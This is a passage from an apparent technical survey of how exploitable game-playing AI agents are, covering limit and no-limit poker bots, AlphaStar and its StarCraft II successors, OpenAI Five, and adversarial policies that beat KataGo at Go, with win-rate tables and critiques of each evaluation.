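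| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – |

Hyperborean 2009 solved its abstract game in separate fragments. This allowed much finer groups of hands but came with no guarantee. It lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was far more exploitable than they were.

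CFR-BR used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011, but it looked for the strategy within that game that was least exploitable in real poker, instead of solving the abstract game itself. This cut exploitability from 106 to 37. So about two thirds of the 2011 program's exploitability came from optimizing against an opponent limited to the abstract game, and at most 37 was unavoidable given how hands were grouped. The two programs' losses to Cepheus were too close to tell apart.

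Why call a program with an exploitability of 0.986 an essential solution? Bowling and colleagues imagine a person who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. For the total to be distinguishable from luck at 95% confidence, the average win per hand must be at least

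$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx 0.001\ \text{big blinds} = 1\ \text{mbb/h}$$

Cepheus is just below this. An opponent playing perfectly against it would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over a lifetime of play, with a standard deviation of 39,000, and would have about a 6% chance of losing overall.

The threshold depends on how fast people play, and a computer playing a thousand hands a second would get through the same number of hands in 17 hours. The figure of 0.986 mbb/h is more useful. Because the calculation covers every possible opponent, no person or machine can win more than that from Cepheus on average when the two alternate seats. The result also shows that the value of the game is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h in favour of the dealer.

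### Competition bots in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any number of chips, is too large to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling instead used local best response, the exploiter that looks one action ahead, to test the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean and the programs that finished second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. The developers of the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, couldn't support the test in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its strategy had been stripped of randomness to fit the competition's disk limit.

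In each setting, the researchers dealt 50,000 hands and played each one twice with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. Stacks were 200 big blinds. The exploiter could use only certain bets, and in some settings it checked and called through the first two betting rounds. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in mbb/h with 95% margins of error. Two cells are empty because the researchers didn't know which bet sizes Slumbot and Act1 used internally.

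| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The bot's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
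| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

The highest figure in each column is the tightest lower bound on exploitability. The least exploitable bot, Act1, lost 3,302 ± 122, which puts its exploitability above 3,180 with 97.5% confidence. Against its worst opponent, each of the four bots would therefore have lost less than a quarter as much if it had folded every hand. Even against an exploiter that never bet, Hyperborean 2013 lost more than it would have by always folding.

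The competition results did not show how exploitable these programs were. The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/h of each other in every match between them. Slumbot beat Act1, but the exploiter won about 700 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1.

The exploiter usually did better when it waited to bet, including against the player who always calls. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, it won far less from three of the four bots, partly because its early bets made them fold while the pot was still small.

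### Card errors and betting errors

The bots' errors came from grouping hands and from reinterpreting bets that their abstract games left out (betting abstraction). The third row of the table isolates the error from grouping hands, because the exploiter uses only bet sizes in the bot's abstract game and the bot never has to reinterpret a bet. Lisý and Bowling note that recent bots had solved their abstract games well, so the remaining loss came from grouping hands. That loss was more than 4,700 mbb/h for both versions of Hyperborean. Allowing 56 bet sizes raised the 2013 version's loss by about 7% and didn't raise the 2014 version's.

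The full-card bot, by contrast, kept the cards exact but used only two bet sizes, and it lost 2,403 mbb/h because of unfamiliar bets. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that even with so few bet sizes, this bot took almost two terabytes of memory and about 14 CPU-years to solve. Finer card distinctions and more bet sizes both take more memory, so a program that stores its whole strategy in advance can't have enough of both.

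Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction caused considerably more of the exploitability than betting abstraction. Their evidence supports this well for the losses their exploiter found, but the exploiter may have missed more betting errors than card errors. It looks only one action ahead, and it may have been unable to profit from an unusual bet against a bot that was already losing heavily to ordinary ones. The full-card bot also played with stacks of 100 big blinds, half the depth of the other bots' stacks, so its 2,403 isn't directly comparable.

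These losses are about ten times larger than those of the limit programs, which also grouped hands. Part of the difference is probably due to bet sizes, since a mistake can lose the entire stack in no-limit hold'em but only a few fixed-size bets in limit.

### How DeepStack avoids these errors

Each time DeepStack has to act, it solves the next part of the hand from the actual position, plays one action from the solution and discards the rest, so it doesn't store a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues, who built DeepStack, call this continual re-solving.

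In a game with hidden information, part of the game can't be solved on its own. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, player 1 writes down a move and lays it face down, and player 2 then works out a reply by assuming that player 1 chose each move a third of the time. Every reply averages zero, so "always rock" looks like a good solution, but player 1 can beat it every time by always playing paper.

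The remedy is to store the most player 1 should be able to earn with each move, which is zero for all three, and to accept only replies that let player 1 earn no more than that. The only such reply is to play each move a third of the time.

DeepStack does the same with poker hands. It keeps two lists: the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played, and a limit on what the opponent may earn with each hand the opponent could have. It updates them as follows:

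- After its own action, it adjusts the probabilities of its own hands by Bayes' rule and takes new limits from the solution it has just computed.
- After a new shared card, it takes the limits that the solution gave for that card and removes hands that the card makes impossible.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule explains why DeepStack can handle unusual bet sizes. It never has to match an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one, because its next solution starts from the actual pot. It also doesn't group hands when it chooses an action.

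DeepStack still approximates later play. In the first two betting rounds, it looks ahead only to the end of the round and uses neural networks to estimate the value of each hand beyond that. Moravčík and colleagues trained these networks on millions of randomly generated poker positions, with inputs that sort hands into 1,000 groups. In the third round, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand but groups hands in the final round. It also considers only a few bet sizes of its own. This keeps each solution to about 10 million decision points and under five seconds on one graphics card, but the limit on exploitability that the researchers prove for their method does not cover this simplified version.

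### DeepStack against the same test

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players from 17 countries in late 2016 and won 486 ± 40 mbb/h after an adjustment for luck. Of the 11 players who finished the full 3,000 hands, it beat 10 by a statistically significant margin.

Moravčík and colleagues also ran local best response. This table shows the exploiter's winnings in mbb/h against DeepStack and three of the earlier programs.

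| Exploiter's options | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full-card bot | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 ± 214 |

The exploiter lost to DeepStack in every setting. It did no better in the setting in the last row, which targets the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its networks. Changing the bet sizes that DeepStack considers for its own actions made no clear difference either. With three different sets of bet sizes, the exploiter lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h.

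Moravčík and colleagues report the resulting lower bound as zero, which doesn't show how exploitable DeepStack is. The full-card bot also beat the exploiter in the first two rows, but the third row shows how exploitable it was.

DeepStack passed the 56-size test that the full-card bot failed, so it doesn't share that bot's weakness. It also plays its cards well enough that a one-step exploiter can't profit. The test leaves out opponents who plan further ahead, for example by calling now to set up a bluff two rounds later, or by steering the hand towards positions where the networks' estimates are poor. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search or DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than earlier programs, though both could be true.

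A learned exploiter would be a natural next test because it can discover plans that last several rounds. But in hold'em, Timbers and colleagues tested theirs only against trivial strategies, so their results don't show how much it could win against a strong program.

### Programs after DeepStack

Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, surveys the programs that followed it and gives their match results and design differences but no exploitability figures. Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, re-solves only late in a hand. In the early rounds, it plays a strategy computed in advance for an abstract game. That strategy could contain the same kind of errors that the exploiter found in the competition bots, so DeepStack's test result doesn't carry over to Libratus.

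Supremus is similar to DeepStack but has bigger networks, more training data and a bigger search. One might therefore expect it to do at least as well as DeepStack against local best response, but only a test can show whether it does.

ReBeL, from 2020, drops the limits on what the opponent may earn and instead assumes that the strategy it finds during play is the same as the one that produced its value estimates in training. Schmid objects that this is a strong assumption that prevents the program from searching longer or further in a match than it did in training. His objection identifies a possible source of exploitability but includes no measurement of it.

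Brown, Sandholm and Amos, who built Modicum, measured the exploitability of their method in a smaller game, no-limit flop hold'em, which stops after the second betting round. The method, described in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), looks only part of the way ahead. Where the search stops, the opponent may choose among several prepared strategies for the rest of the hand. The test measured how well the method copes with a bet size that isn't in its precomputed strategy.

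When the method assumed a single fixed strategy for the opponent, it was more exploitable than the best known way of translating the bet into a familiar one. Its exploitability fell as the researchers let the opponent choose from more strategies. They conclude that the method loses very little quality compared with solving to the end of the hand. This is good evidence about one component of Modicum, but the test game was much smaller than the one Modicum was built to play.

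Limited access to programs has also restricted testing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) write in *OpenHoldem* that poker researchers had no standard way to evaluate programs and that almost none of the breakthrough programs were publicly available. Local best response requires a program's action probabilities, so outsiders can't run it on a private program. Li and colleagues propose a standard set of tests that includes local best response and a learned exploiter, and they supply four of their own programs as baselines.

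More recent neural agents learn no-limit hold'em by self-play and are often tested in matches against Slumbot. Fan and Farina's VRPO beat it by a small margin. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained an agent on a single graphics card, and it plays about level with Slumbot. The agent chooses between folding, calling and several bell-shaped distributions of bet sizes. If it picks a distribution, it draws the exact bet from it, so it can bet any amount without a fixed list of sizes.

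An agent that draws with Slumbot could be far more or less exploitable than Slumbot is. The 2016 version lost 4,020 mbb/h to local best response, though it finished within 24 mbb/h of its closest rivals. The 4,020 figure may no longer apply, because the current version improves on the program that won the 2018 competition.

Kubíček and colleagues also ran local best response, with an exploiter that could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. The full-card bot looked unbeatable against an exploiter limited to the same actions. This test can reveal errors in how an agent plays its cards, but not weaknesses against other bet sizes, which are the main thing to check in an agent designed to handle any bet.

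## How exploitable were the StarCraft and Dota 2 agents?

The methods that showed poker programs were exploitable don't work for StarCraft II. Local best response needs a list of every hand the opponent might hold, but in StarCraft the hidden information is the position and make-up of an entire army, which has too many possibilities to list. AlphaStar also had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions in a typical ten-minute game. Researchers learned about its weaknesses from opponents that trained alongside it, teams that later rebuilt it, and people who beat it.

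In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings.

If both players choose the same race on a symmetric map, the value of the game is zero. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and ignore draws. An opponent who beats an agent in a fraction $p$ of such games then proves that

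$$\text{exploitability} \ge 2p-1$$

so an exploiter with a 70% win rate proves an exploitability of at least 0.4.

### Ten wins and one loss

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, five against each. TLO normally plays Zerg but played Protoss, and MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. According to *AlphaStar*, the January 2019 post announcing the result, DeepMind drew the agents without replacement from an equilibrium mixture of the players in the training league, so neither professional met the same agent twice in a series.

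Neither professional could use what he learned about one agent in the next game, because each game was against a different agent. MaNa played one game against each of five agents, and people usually need several games to find a weakness and confirm it.

These agents also had an advantage over human players because they could observe everything near their units at once, while humans see one screen of the map and must move a camera to see the rest. DeepMind then trained a version that used a camera too, and MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for seven days. One game isn't enough to tell whether the loss came from a lasting weakness, bad luck or too little training. But the camera version had rated above 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost level with the version without a camera and above both professionals. An internal rating is based on games against other agents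 in the league, so it can be high despite a weakness that none of them has learned to exploit.

### The league and its exploiters

The final version of the StarCraft agent appeared in October 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents that trained for 44 days and saved copies of themselves along the way. Three were main agents, one for each race, which trained to beat the whole league. Three were main exploiters, which trained only to beat the main agents. The other six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

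All twelve agents were first trained to imitate human players. The main agents never restarted, but a main exploiter saved a copy of itself and reset to its imitation-trained starting point once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps would take roughly 22 hours.

The main agents played the saved copies under a matching rule that favours difficult opponents. If agent $A$ beats opponent $B$ with probability $x$, $B$ gets a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For example, if $p=1$ and a main agent beats one saved copy in every game, another in 90% of games and a third in half of them, the weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent plays five sixths of these games against the third copy. With uniform matching, a rare but effective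 counter-strategy would make up so little of the training that the agent could ignore it.

The main agents kept improving throughout, while the main exploiters' performance fell. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents became more robust. That is plausible, but the exploiters may also have done worse because they had too little time to train. Each one started from the same imitation agent and trained for at most a day, while towards the end its target had trained for more than 40 days. Exploiters would do worse over time even if the main agents still had serious weaknesses, as long as those weaknesses took more than a day to find.

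The published measure of the decline also doesn't isolate exploiters' games against the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues chart each saved player's Elo rating, calculated from games against the whole league and a built-in bot. An exploiter whose one strategy beats the main agent but loses to every other player would get a low rating.

The size of the league gives a rough idea of how often exploiters reached their target of a 70% win rate. If every exploiter had run to its time limit at 50,000 steps a second, the league would have saved about 1,000 players in 44 days, including the regular copies of the main agents, and each early success would have raised that number. The league actually saved almost 900, so training probably ran a little slower than the stated speed, and most exploiters probably ran out of time before reaching the target. This is weaker evidence about the main exploiters,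 which would have supplied only about one in seven of the saved players. An exploiter that ran out of time may also have been winning 60% of its games, which would still reveal a weakness.

### What changes when the exploiters are removed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map, only Protoss agents and a limit of 10 billion steps.

| League | Elo of the main agent | Relative population performance |
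|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the paper's Elo formula, the 284-point gap between the first and last rows means the agent from the full league would win about two thirds of its games against the agent trained without exploiters. Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Each league plays its best mixture of members against the other, and the score is one side's average result. Vinyals and colleagues use this measure for exploitability, but it counts only opponents in the leagues, so strategies that no league has discovered don't affect it.

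Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), Tencent researchers who built a smaller league for *TStarBot-X*, doubt that league exploiters do anything special. They suspect that the main agent would improve just as much from the same number of extra games against itself and its past copies, but they didn't test this.

The experiment also compared ways of choosing opponents when there were no exploiters. An agent that played only its current self reached an Elo of 1,519, and one that spent half its games on difficult past opponents reached 1,540. Despite their similar ratings, the pure self-play agent was much more vulnerable to its own past versions. Its worst win rate against them, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

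In the paper, Vinyals and colleagues also compared learning algorithms by testing a newly trained agent against a fixed group of league players, an even mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters.

| Learning method of the attacking agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic method (V-trace) | 49% |
| With a different way of learning position values | 73% |
| With extra learning from better-than-expected games as well | 82% |
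| Full method, but values learned without the opponent's information | 22% |

The target was the same in every row, so its exploitability was too. The third row shows that this exploitability was at least about 0.64. The attackers that won 49% and 22% did no better than a copy of the target would have, so they missed an existing weakness. These targets were early, specialized players, much weaker than the final main agents. But the main exploiters' scores also depended on how well they learned in the time they had.

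### Seventeen strategies held out of training

Testing with opponents from outside the league avoids part of this problem. Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 Protoss agents, each to follow one strategy they picked from human play, such as an early attack with flying units. These agents trained without exploiters and didn't join the main league. Each played 160 games against the main agents at different stages of training.

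The main agents beat a steadily larger share of the 17 held-out agents as training went on. (The chart's caption describes the share that beat the main agents, but the axis label and main text describe the reverse, which also fits the paper's conclusion.) This improvement is better evidence of robustness than the exploiters' falling ratings, because the league could not have adapted to these particular opponents.

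This test still covers only known strategies. The held-out agents learned to play their strategies well in general, and none trained to beat AlphaStar. A best response might combine an ordinary opening with a small trick that works only because of one of AlphaStar's habits, and no one would think to include that in a list of interesting human strategies.

### A ranking above 99.8% of players

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the official online service, which chose its opponents and maps. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

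The result shows that AlphaStar was very strong against opponents who hadn't prepared for it. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents, so a player who had worked out how to beat it would have needed to recognize it first. The researchers stopped an earlier test of the half-trained version because the anonymity failed after 50 games, and in the final test they spread the games over several accounts. They state that these conditions don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation in repeated games.

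A second DeepMind post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), quotes MaNa as saying that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

DeepMind published AlphaStar's replays, and other researchers found games in which it lost to unusual strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, reports that players in Grandmaster, the top human league, easily beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds defensive gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often missed what its opponent was preparing.

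The cannon rush was one of the 17 held-out strategies used to test AlphaStar, and it was popular among the early agents in the January league until later agents abandoned it. AlphaStar still lost to Grandmasters who used it, possibly because they carried it out differently from the agents, so a defence that worked against the agents failed against the people. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the final version or an earlier one lost these games.

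Han and colleagues found that the final version of AlphaStar also lost to a human Zerg player who left one worker hidden near its side of the map. AlphaStar ignored the worker, and the human won with an early attack that combined workers and defensive structures. AlphaStar was also predictable when it played Zerg itself, building mainly the same four kinds of unit in every game against another Zerg player.

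These losses show that AlphaStar had weaknesses, but nobody has measured how large they were. A few wins by strong players aren't enough to estimate how often the same strategy would work if repeated, and AlphaStar could have lost some of those games by chance.

### TStarBot-X

Later teams had less computing power, which made it harder to produce useful exploiters. TStarBot-X played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, using 288 graphics cards, while AlphaStar's league used 3,072 specialized processor cores. Han and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster, although it also had to learn three races and four maps.

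They first copied AlphaStar's league. At their speed, giving each exploiter as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than 10 days per attempt, so they shortened the attempts. The exploiters then couldn't catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. After five days, almost all the agents in the league were building the same five kinds of unit. An earlier 20-day version of the experiment had much the same result.

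Han and colleagues replaced the league exploiters with three kinds that had a head start:

- *Specific exploiters* begin from one of six imitation agents, each trained on human games with a particular unit or strategy.
- *Evolutionary exploiters* continue from the earlier exploiter that does best against the main agent.
- *Adaptive evolutionary exploiters* continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so that the main agent gets opponents close to its own level.

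The new league used a much wider range of units. After 33 days it had saved 117 players, and the main agent won more than half of its games against almost all of them. Three human players tested TStarBot-X, each in a short series that let them adjust between games. After 8 days of training, a player from Diamond, a strong amateur division, lost every game (five according to the paper's text, four according to its table). One player from the higher Master division lost 5–0 after about 25 days, and another lost 4–1 after 33 days.

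The winner of that one game used Lurkers, which attack while hidden underground. TStarBot-X built the unit that can detect them but didn't use it properly. One win in a series of five could have come from luck or from a strategy that would have kept working.

Stronger exploiters also caused a problem. For a while, the best exploiter in the league blocked the entrance to its base with buildings and then attacked with flying units. The main agent learned to counter this by building anti-aircraft defences as soon as it saw a blocked entrance, before any sign of flying units. Han and colleagues describe this as overfitting to strong exploiters. If an opponent blocked the entrance and then attacked on the ground, the agent would have wasted some of its resources. This new weakness would remain at least until another exploiter punished the habit.

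### ROA-Star's directed exploiters

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built ROA-Star to address both the weak exploiters and the poor scouting. They too rebuilt AlphaStar, for Protoss against Protoss on one map, and found that its exploiters lost their advantage over the main agent late in training. They suspect that free exploration no longer finds useful strategies once the main agent is strong, so ROA-Star gives its exploiters a direction to explore.

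AlphaStar already had a way to describe a strategy. A short code, called $z$, records the first 20 buildings and units that a human player made in one game, along with some totals. AlphaStar's main agents often trained with a reward for following such a code, but its exploiters didn't. From about 121,000 human games, Huang and colleagues selected 193 varied codes. During training, they recorded how often the main agent won with each code and how closely it followed the instructions. Their league had one main agent and three exploiters. Each time an exploiter restarted, it became one of the following:

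- An *exploitative exploiter* (30% of restarts) takes a code with which the main agent already wins often. It starts as a copy of the main agent and practises that one strategy, so it tends to find errors in how the main agent controls its units.
- An *explorative exploiter* (50%) takes a code that the main agent follows badly. It starts from the imitation agent and looks for weaknesses in the choice of strategy.
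- An ordinary exploiter (20%) has no code and explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

Explorative exploiters needed a different reward. AlphaStar's reward for following a code measures how similar the agent's list of buildings and units is to the target list, so an agent can score well by making the common items and leaving out the one building that the strategy depends on. Huang and colleagues instead gave credit for each correct item only until the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed.

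They checked this on six build orders that the main agent rarely followed. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters never completed any of the six, so they couldn't have used these strategies to look for weaknesses. With the new reward, they made the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had made all the earlier items correctly. Over ten days of training, ROA-Star's exploiters also produced more varied strategies than the AlphaStar copy's, including "proxy" strategies that put key buildings outside the player's own base.

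To improve scouting, the researchers trained a network on human games to predict what the opponent was building from what the agent could see. Agents received this prediction as an input and earned a reward for scouting that made it more accurate. The next table shows win rates after five days of training. Each opponent learned one fixed strategy and never trained against an exploiter.

| Opponent's strategy | AlphaStar copy | Copy with opponent prediction |
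|---|---|---|
| Void Rays (flying units) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Shrine outside the base (for invisible units) | 50% | 56% |
| Blink Stalkers (units that teleport short distances) | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors (slow, explosive units) | 48% | 58% |

The Stalker opponent beat the AlphaStar copy in about 78% of games, so the copy's exploitability was at least about 0.56. The opponent wasn't trained specifically against the copy, and one that was might have won more often.

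The main comparison was a tournament among all the saved players from the first ten days of both leagues, with 100 games for every pair. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% of its games on average, and the AlphaStar copy won 70.2%. Against its toughest opponent, ROA-Star's agent won 44% of games, while the copy won only 1% against its own, which puts the copy's exploitability close to the maximum of 1.

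ROA-Star's worst result of 44% doesn't prove that it was either easy or hard to exploit. A win rate over 100 games between equal players has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the lowest of many such results is partly bad luck. The tournament also favored ROA-Star. Its main agent had trained against many of the players, and the others came from a league whose exploiters were known to be weaker, while the copy faced ROA-Star's exploiters for the first time. A fairer test would freeze both agents and train new exploiters against each one with the same budget.

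The 1% figure is also for the copy, not DeepMind's agent. The copy trained for about 10 billion steps over ten days, roughly a twentieth as many as each of AlphaStar's main agents, so the original may have had no weakness that severe.

### Twenty games against the same professional

ROA-Star trained for 50 days before it faced professionals. Short matches give people little time to find a weakness, so Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play 20 games each, ten in one session and ten a week later. The players could watch replays between sessions, and the researchers encouraged them to try different methods. A fourth player, herO, played two best-of-three matches.

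| Professional | Rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the players didn't find a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. The totals support that, and no comparable test of AlphaStar took place. But ROA-Star took an early lead against all three of its 20-game opponents, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Since it finished level with Jieshi and MacSed, it must have lost more games than it won against them after its early lead. The later games are the better guide to exploitability because the players knew more about how the agent played by then, and the test stopped while the trend was still in their favour.

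The players' incentives may also have mattered. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat 100 yuan a game. Cyan won the fewest games of the three, though a difference of two wins in 20 could easily be chance. A player who spent several months looking for a weakness, with a prize for finding one, would test the agent harder than any of these three did.

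### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, with each player controlling one character, called a hero. The definition of exploitability still applies if each team counts as a single player. OpenAI Five trained a group of agents together, one side against another, using a scaled-up version of PPO and hand-written rewards. According to Han and colleagues, its training used 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores, more than three times as many CPU cores as AlphaStar's.

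Vinyals and colleagues report that OpenAI Five defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players. They note that the matches used simplified rules and a limited selection of heroes, and that hand-written code handled some parts of the game for the agents. The hero limit also applied to the human players, which ruled out many strategies they might have used to win. Similarly, the full-card poker bot looked strong until an opponent could make bets outside the bot's simplified game.

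Even within those rules, the 99.4% win rate is an average over opponents, and exploitability depends only on the best one. Suppose one opponent in 200 knows a strategy that always wins, and the agent beats everyone else. The agent would have a win rate of 99.5% and an exploitability of 1. If it lost an occasional close game to many opponents, its win rate could be the same and its exploitability far lower. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check whether the same opponents kept winning, and whether others could win by copying them.

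## Why do superhuman Go agents still lose to trained adversaries?

Most of the exploiters AlphaStar faced trained alongside it, each for a short time. In Go, researchers have frozen finished agents and trained new opponents against them, in some cases for thousands of GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day). Go also has no hidden information, so bluffing and scouting play no part in the results.

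### AlphaZero in chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their AlphaZero agents. In Go, it won at every search setting by taking advantage of computer scoring. In chess, it beat a version saved after 50,000 training batches but none saved at 100,000 or later.

The agent attacked in the 2022 revision of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) was strong, but perhaps not superhuman. The revision used a different copy of AlphaZero, and the revised exploiter won 90% of its Go games when that copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, or steps of search, before each move. The copy had never played a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs. A chain through GnuGo, a weak open-source program, puts it among the world's top 300 players. Of two chains through Pachi, a stronger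 program, one puts it at about 100th and the other just below first. A chain through earlier versions of AlphaGo puts it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost 4–1 to one of them.

Timbers and colleagues suspected that the chess exploiter failed because it never won a game to learn from. Wang and colleagues' attacks on KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, lend this some support. Their adversary (their word for an exploiter) also started from a random network, but it first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one only after winning more than half its games. Later training stages raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

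### Two adversaries against KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass. The adversary searched ahead as KataGo does, except that at KataGo's turns it drew the move from KataGo's network. This understates KataGo's strength because it leaves out KataGo's search, but simulating that search in full would have multiplied the compute needed.

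The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, areas that still contain the adversary's stones don't count as KataGo's territory. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. Just before passing, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86.

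This attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits or more. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it wins in a different way.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. A human would easily capture the small group inside first. The network typically estimates KataGo's winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

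This is the cyclic attack. The table shows how it did against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. If the adversary plays each colour half the time, and ignoring sampling error, a win rate of 97.3% means exploitability is at least about 0.95, and a win rate of 72% means it is at least 0.44. The 0.44 figure is uncertain because the 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, which leaves a margin of about 13 percentage points. Search clearly helps KataGo, but it doesn't remove the weakness at any practical depth.

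Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%. A version of the adversary with about half as much training won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues note that the adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A team that stopped before then might have reported that KataGo with search was hard to exploit. In another experiment, the adversary started as a copy of KataGo, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, although the researchers can't exclude later improvement.

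### Three defences and what beat them

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against this kind of weakness. They wanted a Go agent that doesn't make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably with a small training budget. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished agent.

The table gives each adversary's training compute as a share of the compute used to train the defended agent. That figure includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. All the adversaries used 600 visits per move.

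| Defence | New adversary | Agent's visits | Adversary's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
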